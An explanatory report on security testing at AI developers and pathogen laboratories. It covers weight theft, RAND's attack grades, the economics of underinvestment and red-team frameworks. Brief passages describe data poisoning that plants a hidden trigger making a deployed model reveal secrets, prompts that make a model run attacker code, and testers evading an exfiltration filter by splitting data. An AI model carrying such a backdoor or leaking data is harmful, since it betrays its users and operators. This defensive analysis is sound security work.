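# Security testing of research organisations that handle sensitive AI and biological work

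## What these organisations hold, who might attack them and what a security test is

A security test is an attack that its target has agreed to. An organisation asks people to break into its computers, buildings or staff accounts and report how they did it, so that it can fix the weaknesses before a criminal or foreign intelligence service uses them. Many kinds of business buy such tests, but some research organisations have an unusual reason to, because a break-in could harm people who have never dealt with them. These organisations include the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, the laboratories that work on dangerous pathogens, and the suppliers and institutes that work with them.

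### What an intruder could take, alter or switch off

The most valuable thing an AI developer owns is its model weights, a very large file of the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, covers how to protect weights from theft, because they are the product of expensive computing power, data and methods. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, on the same 2024 figures.

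Shareholders bear the loss of that money, but a stolen model can also harm the public. A developer that serves its model over the internet can watch what customers ask, refuse some requests and close accounts, while a thief who runs a copy on his own machines faces none of these controls. If the model is good at hacking, or at helping someone through the steps of making a weapon, the thief can choose whom to harm with it. No one can recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model leaked permanently, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Losing an unreleased model is worse in one respect, because its developer may not have finished finding out what it can do, let alone training it to refuse dangerous requests.

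Training methods are also worth stealing, because a thief with the chips, data and engineers to use one can improve every model he trains from then on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same institute, reports that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that got hold of this technique before publication would have gained no model, but could have made all its later ones far more useful. The developer loses its lead when a method is stolen, but the paper takes no position on whether everyone else loses too, since many methods improve AI across the board and people disagree about whether spreading them is good.

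An intruder may also want to make a lasting change to a system. Someone who can write to the training data may plant a behaviour that stays hidden until it is triggered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe poisoned data that makes a deployed model reveal secrets in this way. Customers could be harmed for a long time without knowing. Data centres also depend on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. An intruder who turns off the cooling takes down the service and whatever customers have built on it.

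In a biological laboratory, the dangerous item is often a vial in a freezer, which someone has to remove in person. But computers typically run the door badges, cameras and inventory, so an attacker who controls them can let an accomplice in and then alter the inventory to hide the theft. If the thief or a buyer releases a pathogen that spreads between people, it may infect people on other continents.

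Sequence data, the genetic code of an organism, can partly replace a physical sample, since a skilled laboratory can build some viruses from the sequence alone. Much of this data is public, which limits what a thief gains. Unpublished sequences matter more, and so do protocols, the step-by-step records of how to grow or modify an organism, which could spare a hostile group many failed attempts. If an attacker tampers with a sequence that a company uses to design a vaccine or diagnostic test, the error may go unnoticed until it affects patients.

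The building itself can also be a target. High-containment laboratories (biosafety level 3 or 4), which are built for work on dangerous pathogens, normally keep the air pressure inside lower than outside so that air leaks in rather than out. Software often controls the fans that maintain this difference. An attacker who stops or reverses them endangers the staff first and perhaps the neighbourhood later, though filters, sealed cabinets and protective suits are further barriers to an outbreak.

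### Why anyone expects states to attack

In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR means global catastrophic risk), Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), two staff members of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expected states and others to mount ever better attacks on leading AI projects. They saw two ways this could end badly. A careless or malicious group might steal a transformative system and so be the first to use one. The prospect of theft might also make everybody hurry. A project with a comfortable lead has time for long safety checks, but its managers will be more willing to run them if they trust that nobody will steal the system in the meantime.

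Zabel and Muehlhauser argued more narrowly about biology that people who study how to stop an attack write down where the defences are weak, which an attacker would like to read. A desk researcher who compares countermeasures for different pathogens can produce such notes without doing any lab work. Zabel and Muehlhauser also thought that some states were running bioweapons programmes and that states are the most likely to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. They based the first belief partly on public statements and partly on private conversations that a reader cannot check.

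They also complained that Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help its grantees and still had not found one. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures running large teams elsewhere, and the job did not fit a standard profile.

In 2022, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, by Ladish and Heim, took up the argument and added more targets. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic, an AI developer, and Heim worked on AI governance. They begin with why states might attack. States already act as if AI will improve drones, submarine detection and hacking tools, they want the economic gain, and their officials can read the public arguments about the strategic importance of advanced AI. Officials who believe those arguments have a motive even if the arguments are wrong.

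On this account, these organisations are difficult to defend against ordinary criminals and extremely difficult to defend against a state. Each developer on a large AI project has a laptop and some access to the models, and there can be many developers. The paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had 31 authors. The software is also large. The Linux kernel, one component among many, has over 20 million lines of code.

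Suppliers are also possible targets, because attackers often break into a vendor to reach its customers, and because a country that export bans have cut off from a technology may want the designs. Governance researchers are possible targets because a state may think they hold strategic information about systems in development. For suppliers, Ladish and Heim cite a real case, the hacking group Lapsus$'s break-in at the chip designer Nvidia, but it fits poorly with their argument about state attackers because early hints pointed to teenagers. For governance researchers, they offer a plausible motive but no case.

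A reader agreed in the comments that guarding against states is very hard, but said it was not particularly relevant because little of the research that advances AI spreads between researchers through espionage.

Rivals can improve their models without breaking into a laboratory. They can read published research, and laboratories with less computing power also invent techniques of their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which devised new training and design techniques. Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, pointed out that big developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have documented several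 named Chinese entities distilling American models at scale, and defences around the weights don't prevent this because the copier never needs the weights. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cautions that it is uncertain how much ability distillation transfers.

Still, the objection is about know-how in general, and it is weakest for what these organisations actually keep secret, such as a model's weights, which nobody can get by reading a paper. Whether it holds for unpublished methods is disputed. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* lists them as the first thing to guard, years before the weights, and claims that a spy could collect them at San Francisco parties. Neither it nor the commenter gives a count of thefts. A count would be hard to get, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state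 attacks they knew of had never become public. The public record could therefore be thin whether theft were rare or common.

Espionage can also do damage without being the main channel. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on a model of technology races in which safety depends on the leader having time to spare. Spies shrink the lead and make the rivals more hostile to each other. The comment is a fair reason not to spend much on guarding what a developer is about to publish anyway. It barely changes the case for guarding weights and unreleased models, and it doesn't apply to sabotage or pathogens.

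### Grading the attack and the defence

A security test needs a more specific threat to design around than "a state might attack". RAND sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each being the protection needed against attacks of the same-numbered grade.

| Grade | What the attacker brings, at most | Example | Matching level, with one of its measures |
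|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist trying the same trick on thousands of addresses | SL1: a second login step besides the password |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000, own tools | A lone criminal looking for an easy target | SL2: weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less skill and money but real access | A ransomware gang, or an angry researcher | SL3: staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
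| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, state backing | A standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency | SL4: hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | One of the few operations a leading state cares about most | SL5: stored weights sit on a completely isolated network |

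The grades describe operations, and one attacker can mount operations of several grades. The most capable states can run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year and keep OC5 for a handful of targets. So an organisation that expects a particular country to target it still has to estimate how much that country would spend on the attack. RAND put insiders and criminal gangs in the same grade because it judged that stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ.

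The definitions also become more tentative at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. RAND thought in 2024 that no organisation could yet build an SL5 system. The experts it interviewed agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lower levels are therefore a more reliable basis for planning a test.

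A high-grade attacker may not need sophisticated methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how AI training methods might leak. In their results, using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems and tricking staff were all feasible for attackers of every grade from OC1 up. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference.

RAND designed this scale for the theft of AI weights. The OC grades still apply fairly well to a biological laboratory, because they describe an attacker's resources, such as ten skilled hackers with a million dollars, and these don't depend on the target. The security levels apply less well. Their measures suit a file so large that copying it takes time and attracts notice, whereas a vial fits in a pocket. RAND also left sabotage out of scope, so the levels were not designed for an attacker who wants to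 stop a laboratory's ventilation fans. "SL3" at a laboratory can therefore only mean "enough to stop an OC3 attack", without RAND's list of measures.

### Five ways to examine an organisation's security

Suppose a laboratory has a remote-access server that missed an important update, and a technician who uses one password for everything. The type of security test its managers order determines what they learn about these weaknesses.

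In a **vulnerability scan**, a program checks the software at a given list of network addresses against a catalogue of known flaws and lists the matches, usually ranked by severity. The list would include the server but not the technician, and it wouldn't show whether an attacker could use the server to reach anything important. Scans are easy to repeat and rarely find nothing. RAND cited automated scan data that showed known vulnerabilities or other security issues on about 40 percent of websites.

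A **compliance audit** checks an organisation against a written standard. Auditors read policies, interview staff, examine a sample of systems and record which requirements the organisation meets. If the standard sets a deadline for updates and the server is in the sample, they catch the missed update. Regulators rely on audits. In a separate study of compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear, chemicals and health care, RAND lists security requirements and the verification of compliance as two of a regime's four foundations. But RAND warns in its report on weights that an organisation can follow every instruction in a loosely written framework and remain insecure.

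In a **penetration test**, testers look for weaknesses in an agreed set of systems and use them to break in, all within a fixed time. Here they would enter through the old server, note what they could reach from it and write up the route with advice on how to close it. The managers would then have proof that the flaw matters. They would have learned nothing about systems outside the agreed set, and perhaps little about their defenders, who often know that a test is under way.

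A **red-team exercise** starts from an attacker and a goal, for example an OC3 gang that wants the laboratory's unpublished sequence data. The testers choose their own route within the rules of engagement, the written agreement on what they may attack, how and when, and when they must stop. They might phone the technician, posing as the help desk, instead of attacking the server. They also try to stay hidden, because the exercise tests the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. The managers get an account of what the testers did, compared with what the SOC noticed and when, but not a full list of flaws, because the testers needed only one way in.

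**Assumed breach** is a starting condition for a penetration test or a red-team exercise. The organisation gives the testers access inside its network, such as an ordinary employee's account, and they see how far they can get. This saves the weeks they might spend getting in, and it closely imitates the angry researcher in OC3. The test shows how much damage an attacker could do with one stolen password, but not how hard that password would be to steal.

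An organisation's own staff can do all of this work. An independent assessment is a security test by people who do not report to or depend on those responsible for that security. RAND's security levels include external reviews from SL2 upwards and an elite outside red team from SL3 upwards.

AI developers also use the word "red-teaming" for testing a model's behaviour. Testers write prompts that try to make the model misbehave, for instance by giving instructions for a weapon, and report the prompts that worked. A model may refuse every one of these requests even though its weights are stored on a badly protected server.

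Testing a model and testing the organisation overlap when the model has access to the organisation's own systems. RAND lists prompts that make a computer run an attacker's code as one way to reach the model's weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access may show employees material they have no permission to see. In these cases, prompting the model is a legitimate part of testing the organisation. Where the model has no such access, a developer's statement that it has red-teamed the model does not show whether testers have tried to steal it.

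## Why research organisations spend too little on security

An organisation that orders a security test pays for both the test and the fixes. If it holds model weights or pathogens, most of the people this protects are outsiders who will never pay it for that protection. The harm they would suffer from weak security is an externality, a cost of one party's decision that falls on others. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, argues that externalities may make it rational for private firms to invest less in cybersecurity than would be best for society.

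How much a research organisation underspends on security depends on how much protection each dollar buys. Nobody knows this well for any real organisation, but there is a standard model of how to decide what to spend.

### How much security is worth buying

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) examines how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) treats algorithms and intellectual property as information, so model weights and unpublished sequence data qualify.

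*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, defines the firm's vulnerability v as the probability of a breach under current conditions. A breach would cost the firm L. Spending a further z on security lowers the probability of a breach from v to S(z,v). The expected loss falls from vL to S(z,v)L, but the firm has also spent z, so it wants the z that minimises S(z,v)L + z. It should keep spending while the next dollar removes more than a dollar of expected loss and stop when the next dollar removes exactly one, which is where −(∂S/∂z)L = 1.

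Gordon and Loeb put a few conditions on S. Spending nothing leaves the risk at v, and a firm with no vulnerability stays that way. More spending always helps, though each dollar helps less than the one before, and enough money brings the risk as close to zero as the firm likes. They then tried two families of curves that meet these conditions:

- S(z,v) = v/(αz+1)^β
- S(z,v) = v^(αz+1)

The constants α and β describe how productive the spending is. For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best z is less than vL/e, or about 37 percent of the expected loss. A firm that expects to lose $2 million should therefore never spend more than about $740,000 to prevent it. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both men taught, summarised the lesson as advice to spend only a small fraction of the expected loss.

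The 37 percent figure is a poor budgeting rule because it is a ceiling, and the best amount can be far lower. The figure also depends on the choice of curve. Colorado State University's *Gordon-Loeb Models*, a set of course slides, notes that the model came from economic concepts without any data.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for every curve that met their conditions. Hausken published the first counterexamples, but his curves broke those conditions. One was S-shaped, meaning that the first dollars spent reduce the risk very little. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* then gave a counterexample that met the conditions. It starts with S(z,v) = v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the price of removing the threat, and adjusts the far end of the curve so that the risk never reaches zero. With k just above 2, the best spending approaches 50 percent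 of the expected loss. Dropping a smoothness requirement as well lets k fall towards 1, and the best spending then approaches 100 percent.

In the extreme case, a laboratory expects to lose $2 million and can remove the threat for $1.9 million, and risk falls in proportion to spending. Every dollar spent prevents about $1.05 in expected losses, so the laboratory should spend the full $1.9 million.

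The 37 percent ceiling holds if the share of the *remaining* risk that each dollar removes stays the same or shrinks as spending grows, but it can fail if that share grows. The share could well grow in security, where closing nine of ten ways in may not help much against an attacker willing to look for the tenth.

### What changes when other people bear the loss

A hypothetical laboratory has a one in five chance of a breach, so v = 0.2, and its risk follows the first family of curves with β = 1 and α = 1 per million dollars. If it spends z million dollars on security, its breach risk falls to 0.2/(z+1). The first million halves the risk, and halving it again takes another two million. A breach would cost the laboratory $10 million in lost work, legal fees and lost funding, and would cost society as a whole, including the laboratory, $1 billion.

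With money in millions, the stopping rule for this curve is z = √(0.2L) − 1, so the answer depends on the value of L the directors use.

| | Directors count only the laboratory's $10m | Directors count the full $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $0.41m | $13.1m |
| Remaining breach risk | 14.1% | 1.4% |
| Expected loss to everyone | $141.4m | $14.1m |
| Spending plus expected loss | about $142m | about $27m |

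Directors who limit security spending to $0.41 million are making a sound financial choice for their laboratory, since the next dollar would save it less than a dollar. But that dollar would save everyone combined about $100. If a breach cost the laboratory itself less than $5 million, it would be financially better off spending nothing on security.

The $1 billion is made up, but there would still be a large gap if the true figure were much lower. On this curve, the best spending grows roughly with the square root of the loss. If the total loss were $100 million, the laboratory should still spend about $3.5 million, more than eight times what it would choose for itself.

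Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2015) added this kind of harm to Gordon and Loeb's model in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. They showed that external losses raise the ceiling on worthwhile spending by 37 percent of the expected value of those losses. For the invented laboratory, the ceiling rises from $0.74 million to about $74 million, but the best budget is far below that, at $13.1 million.

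Courts could push organisations to spend more on security by making them pay for the harm they let happen. Farrow and Szanton (2016) examined legal cases in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* to gauge how far courts do this. The worst losses are the hardest to recover through the courts. A thief may use a stolen model years later, when nobody can connect the damage to the theft. And a laboratory with $20 million in assets can't pay a $1 billion judgment, even if it is clearly at fault.

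Some survey evidence fits this account. *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* describes a strong tendency to underinvest, and reports that treating cybersecurity as an important part of a firm's financial reporting controls drives investment. In other words, managers spend more when they see a breach as a threat to their own firm's accounts, which would not show the harm from an outbreak in another country.

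### Buyers and funders cannot see the quality

An organisation might still spend more if good security won it customers or grants. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) explains why good security often doesn't, using the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars. Sellers know whether a car is bad but buyers can't tell, so buyers won't pay extra for a good one, and owners of good cars stop selling. Software buyers can't tell secure products from insecure ones either, so vendors have little reason to spend money on security.

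Customers and funders of research organisations struggle to judge how good their security is. A company choosing between two AI models can compare prices and test scores, but it has no way to check which developer guards its weights better. A grant-maker with two proposals for virus research can read both teams' publications, but their security plans will look much alike. Even after funding one, the grant-maker learns little about its security, because a year without a known breach may mean good defences, no attackers or a theft that nobody noticed.

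Organisations also keep quiet about the breaches they do notice. Sometimes the thieves reveal a breach first. LinkedIn acknowledged a theft of 6.5 million users' encrypted passwords after the hackers had posted them online to get help cracking them. Amir et al. compared firms that disclosed cyberattacks with firms that withheld them, and found that the withholding firms had fewer financial analysts following them, weaker corporate governance and a lower risk of lawsuits. The study covered companies with investors, so it isn't direct evidence about laboratories. But most laboratories have no analysts following them, so they are unlikely to be more forthcoming.

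### One member's weakness exposes the rest

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses airline baggage to show how a partner's behaviour changes the value of an organisation's own protection. An airline can screen every bag it checks in and still load a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that screens nothing. The more likely this is, the less the first airline gains from screening its own bags.

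The same reasoning applies to two institutes that share a data platform. Each has a 20 percent chance of a $10 million breach through its own systems, and a $1.6 million control would remove that chance. If one institute leaves itself unprotected, the other also faces a 30 percent chance of the same loss from an intruder who comes in through the unprotected institute.

If an institute's partner has the control, buying its own is worth $2 million, so the institute buys it. If the partner lacks the control, the institute will suffer the loss 30 percent of the time whatever it does. Its own control then helps only in the other 70 percent of cases and is worth $1.4 million, so the institute doesn't buy it. The two institutes can therefore end up both protected or both unprotected, and neither wants to buy first. Unlike the laboratory in the earlier example, each would willingly pay if it were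 sure the other would too. A promise from each to buy the control might be enough, provided the other could check that it was kept.

Universities do little to check their suppliers' security. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 49 universities and other higher education institutions, interviewed between August and December 2025. Of these, 80 percent had reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers or partners, but only 37 percent had reviewed those from their wider supply chain. Some reviews are superficial. A specialist at one university, who was "75% confident" in its suppliers, said the university simply asked them and did no auditing.

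Only 18 percent of the universities would tell their suppliers about an incident, compared with 47 percent of businesses. A supplier that isn't told won't know to change its passwords or check whether the intruder has also entered its systems.

### Security costs time as well as money

A security measure may cost an AI developer more in delays than in direct spending. In a hypothetical case, a measure costs $5 million and delays a new model by two weeks, at a company that values each day's lead over its rivals at $3 million. The delay costs the company $42 million, which brings the total cost of the measure to $47 million.

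Much of that $42 million isn't lost to the world, because a rival serves the customers in the meantime. If every developer installed the control and took the same two weeks, none would fall behind, and each would pay little more than the original $5 million. But a developer that installs it first pays the full $47 million.

The race also gives developers a reason to protect their weights, since a theft can wipe out their lead. Competition should therefore produce better protection against rivals than against thieves who want a weapon rather than a product to sell, and better protection for the newest model than for older ones. Once a rival has released something better, last year's weights are worth less to their owner, though they may be just as useful to a criminal.

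Strict controls are unpleasant to work under. In an interview included in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky said that governments should arguably require developers to treat their models as top-secret information, on networks cut off from the outside world. But he called the requirements draconian and "incredibly painful". He added that much of what companies need to do is already well known and takes a lot of work to get right. Karnofsky said he was no expert, but his complaint that demand for security staff was far ahead of supply matches what his former colleagues Zabel and Muehlhauser found when they tried to hire someone in security.

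A researcher who has to request access before each experiment notices the inconvenience every day, but nobody can point to a theft that the requirement prevented. A manager will therefore hear many complaints about a security control and very little praise, even if it is worth having.

Universities have a further difficulty because they are meant to be open. Students, visitors and collaborators at other institutions all need access, often from their own laptops. In DSIT's survey, 20 percent of universities allowed access only from devices the institution owned, compared with 66 percent of businesses. Moody's Ratings (2026), which assesses the credit of American universities, also blames divided control, because academic units often run their own systems, sometimes with inconsistent security. A central team may not be able to force an update on a server that the head of a laboratory bought.

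Some security incidents involve an organisation's own staff. DSIT grouped colleges and universities together for this question, and 29 percent of the 77 that had identified an incident reported staff accessing files or networks without authorisation. The figure for businesses was 2 percent.

Research relies heavily on openness, including shared data and visiting scientists, and a university that locked everything down would do less of it. That is an argument for strict rules around the few systems that hold dangerous material and looser rules elsewhere. This approach requires somebody to know which systems those are, but about a fifth of the universities had no written list of their most critical data and systems.

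### Grants, shared IT and disasters that haven't happened

A research grant pays for one project's salaries, reagents and computing time. The login system and the people who watch for intruders serve every project, so they don't fit in any one project's budget. Many grants add a percentage for shared costs, but security has to compete for that money with heating, libraries and roof repairs.

This is an inference about how budgets work, and none of the surveys traces a security gap to a grant rule. They do show shortages of money and staff. *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) reports answers from 130 American campus technology chiefs for the news outlet Inside Higher Ed. Of these, 73 percent said too few IT staff held back their digital plans, and 69 percent named too little investment. Two-thirds had trouble hiring, yet only 27 percent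 said their institutions were raising pay in response. These answers concern IT in general, and the 130 were only 6 percent of the people invited. *Budget Pressures in Higher Education* (Walters) describes similar financial and staffing pressure from a separate survey of more than 100 IT leaders.

In DSIT's interviews, a specialist at one British university said that the team had shrunk from five people to one. They knew they should be installing updates more actively but had "nobody there to do it".

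A director who spends too little on security will also probably leave before a rare disaster happens. If a catastrophic theft has a 1 in 200 chance each year, a director who serves for five years has a 97.5 percent chance of never seeing one. Without a theft, cutting the security budget will look prudent, because the savings will be visible every year.

Managers tend to act once something has gone wrong. Staff at one university in DSIT's interviews had known for a while that their old alumni accounts were a problem. After attackers used some of them, the staff could make a strong case for action and shut about 150,000 unused accounts. Other interviewees said that news of attacks on large companies had helped them get attention. Learning from incidents works tolerably well for phishing, where small incidents are frequent, but it is too late to act after the first theft of model weights or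 pathogens.

### What universities report about their own security

Universities do give cybersecurity attention. EDUCAUSE (2025), an association for technology in American higher education, put it first on its list of ten issues for 2026. All 49 institutions in DSIT's survey sample had a board member or senior manager responsible for cybersecurity, and on most of the survey's measures they look better than British businesses.

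| Answer in DSIT's 2025/2026 survey | Universities (49) | Businesses (2,112) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 98% | 43% |
| Used security monitoring tools | 96% | 32% |
| Ran a penetration test in the past year | 84% | 13% |
| Have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 84% | 34% |
| Took action in all ten areas of the government's security guidance | 45% | 3% |
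| Allow access only from the organisation's own devices | 20% | 66% |

The university figures could be off by up to 12 percentage points because the sample is small. The business column covers firms of all sizes, which makes the universities look better than they would in a comparison with large businesses alone. Among large businesses, 30 percent had acted in all ten areas.

The 98 percent in the first row overstates the harm, because it includes phishing emails and because universities with monitoring tools notice attacks that a small firm would miss. Reported damage is a better sign of harm. Of the colleges and universities that identified an incident, 49 percent reported some damage to their systems, compared with 19 percent of businesses that identified one. At 23 percent of these colleges and universities, attackers had compromised accounts or systems and used them for illicit purposes.

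Security staffing has improved over a longer period. *Cyber Security Posture Survey 2018 Research Findings* (Chapman, Francis and Harre, 2018) found dedicated security staff at 65 percent of UK universities, down from 69 percent the year before. The figure is now 92 percent, according to Jisc's *Cyber-attacks against UK education and research are growing more complex and sophisticated*. Further education colleges are far behind at 37 percent. Jisc, which runs the network connecting Britain's universities and research institutes, conducted both surveys. It also counted seven major incidents across education and research in 2025, down from 17 in 2024, while incidents of all sizes rose from over 11,000 to over 16,000.

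American technology chiefs are fairly content with their defences. In Flaherty and Custer's survey, 70 percent said their leaders made security a priority, and 74 percent said they could respond adequately to an attack. Yet 59 percent listed a critical breach or ransomware attack among the biggest risks up to 2030. When choosing up to three priorities for the next year or two, 60 percent included AI and automation, and 45 percent included security.

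None of these figures shows how much an organisation spends to protect its dangerous holdings, or how that compares with the harm a theft could do. DSIT surveyed teaching institutions, so independent research institutes are missing. A university would also report penetration testing whether it had tested only its public website or the building where it keeps its viruses. The case that research organisations spend too little therefore rests on their incentives and on what their security staff report, rather than on an audit of budgets.

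### Is low spending sometimes sensible?

*Is Cybersecurity a Public Good* argues the opposite, using the financial industry as evidence. Private firms put a great deal of money, staff and planning into security, so they must get enough of the benefit themselves to make it worthwhile.

That works fairly well for a bank, which bears most of the loss from a theft itself, but not for a laboratory. The invented laboratory also spends money on security voluntarily, but its $0.41 million is about 3 percent of what it should spend. Voluntary spending proves only that security has some private benefit, not that the benefit is large enough to bring spending up to the right level.

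A better objection is that security budgets often buy very little. Anderson and Moore compare American banks, which generally had to refund a customer who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, with British banks, which could usually insist that their system was secure and the customer was mistaken. Despite this advantage, the British banks spent more on security and also suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness, because banks that could turn complaints away did not take fraud seriously enough. A large budget is therefore no proof of good security, and an organisation that does not bear the losses may spend its money badly as well as spending too little.

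Even if much security spending is wasted, low spending can still be wrong for the public. If each dollar were only a tenth as effective at the invented laboratory (α = 0.1), the first dollar would save the laboratory 20 cents, so its directors would sensibly spend nothing. That dollar would still save everyone combined $20. The right budget for the public would rise to about $35 million, because reducing the risk would take more money. Spending nothing would be right for the public only if the first million dollars cut the chance of a breach by less than about 0.1 percentage points.

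This result depends on the first dollars spent on security doing the most good, which may not be true against an attack by a state. Hausken's S-shaped curve might fit better, because an institute's first few million dollars may achieve almost nothing against a team of 1,000 people with $1 billion. A half-built defence could then be a waste, and an institute that can't afford a full one might do better to defend itself properly against criminals and give up whatever would attract a state. Karnofsky thought that even partial defences were worth having, because they make a state spend more months on the theft and take more risk of failing or being caught. The delay matters more for an AI model that will soon be out of date than for a pathogen, which will be as dangerous next year as it is now.

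Security can also divert an attack to another organisation instead of preventing it. If five developers hold similar models and a thief would accept any of them, the best-protected developer's security may only send the thief to one of the others. That developer still avoids the theft, so in this case it could even spend more on security than is best for the public. Farrow and Szanton include diversion among their extensions of the Gordon-Loeb model. Diversion matters least for things that only one organisation has, such as a model far ahead of its competitors or an unpublished way of altering a virus.

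Which of these arguments applies to an organisation depends on how its risk of a breach falls as it spends more on security, and Willemson saw no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of curves matched a real organisation's. National statistics can't show which argument applies. For example, the fall in Jisc's major incidents from 17 to seven might reflect better security or a change in what attackers were after. An organisation can learn more by having testers try the same attack before and after it installs a control, which at least shows whether the control stops that attack.

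## How a penetration test or red-team exercise is planned and run

A penetration test of a single website needs little more than a contract, a list of addresses and a date. A red-team exercise takes longer to plan because the testers attack systems in use, and almost nobody at the organisation knows the attack is a test.

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, advisory AA24-326A from the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published in November 2024, describes one such exercise almost from start to finish. An American critical infrastructure organisation, which the advisory does not name, asked CISA to attack it. The exercise lasted about three months, and the testers started with no knowledge of the organisation's technology. They first tried to get in, stay hidden and reach its sensitive business systems. Later they drew attention to themselves on purpose to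 see what the defenders would do.

### The main written methods

The American standards agency NIST published its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115) in 2008. The guide divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and leaves most decisions to the organisation that orders the test.

Financial regulators have since written stricter methods for red-team exercises. British regulators have used one called CBEST since 2014, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains how it works. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a similar method that authorities in the European Union can adopt and organisations outside finance can also use. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made such tests compulsory for some financial firms. The detailed rules, in *Commission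 Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), closely follow TIBER-EU.

CBEST and DORA call their tests "penetration testing", but both are red-team exercises in the sense used here.

| Method | Duration | Who approves the scope | Who chooses the testers | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-115 | The organisation decides | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation decides |
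| CBEST | 9 to 12 months on average, including about 14 weeks for the testing phase | The firm and its regulator | The firm, from companies the Bank of England has accredited | When the regulator asks, when a firm volunteers, or after an incident |
| TIBER-EU | Up to 6 months to prepare, at least 12 weeks of attack, about 18 weeks to close | The firm's board, then the authority | The firm, after the authority has checked their qualifications | Normally every 3 years |
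| DORA | About 4 weeks of threat intelligence, at least 12 weeks of attack | The firm selects the functions to test and the authority checks key documents | The firm, with the authority involved; outside testers at least every third test | At least every 3 years for significant institutions |
| CISA's 2024 case | About 3 months | The organisation agreed the outline with CISA, and its insiders supplied the targets | CISA used its own team | On request |

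The three-year minimum under DORA comes from a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

These projects tend to overrun. The Bank of England's indicative phases for CBEST add up to 34 weeks, or about eight months, but the average project takes nine to twelve months. A firm that used all the time TIBER-EU allows for preparation and closure would need about 14 months, even with the shortest permitted attack.

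Published cost figures are scarce. BAUER GROUP's compliance page, *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, gives a typical budget of €150,000 to €500,000 for a DORA test. The company is not subject to these tests, so the range is a rough guide at best. The upper end is more than the entire security budget that the hypothetical laboratory in the previous section would choose for itself.

If a firm uses its own employees as testers under TIBER-EU, the ECB expects a leader and at least two others, all with at least a year at the firm or its group. The authority must approve this and may do so only in exceptional circumstances, because employees already know what the defenders can detect. Nobody who handles real incidents may be on the team. Significant banks must use outside testers every time. The authority also supplies its own staff, and the European Commission recommends at least two test managers for each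 test.

### Choosing the goal

A red-team exercise needs a goal that testers can clearly reach or fail to reach. Under CBEST, the regulator names the services whose failure would do the most harm, and the firm proposes the systems behind them. They then agree on what the testers will try to do to each system, such as reading or altering its data or stopping it from working. An executive signs the resulting scope document.

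At a research organisation, the goal might be to copy a harmless marker file from the server that holds the model weights, or to change a dummy entry in a pathogen inventory. If the marker file is tiny, testers may copy it out without triggering the controls that would catch someone copying the weights. In the CISA exercise, the testers tried to send out one gigabyte of fake sensitive data, but something, probably a filter on outgoing traffic, blocked it. They succeeded when they sent the data in smaller pieces.

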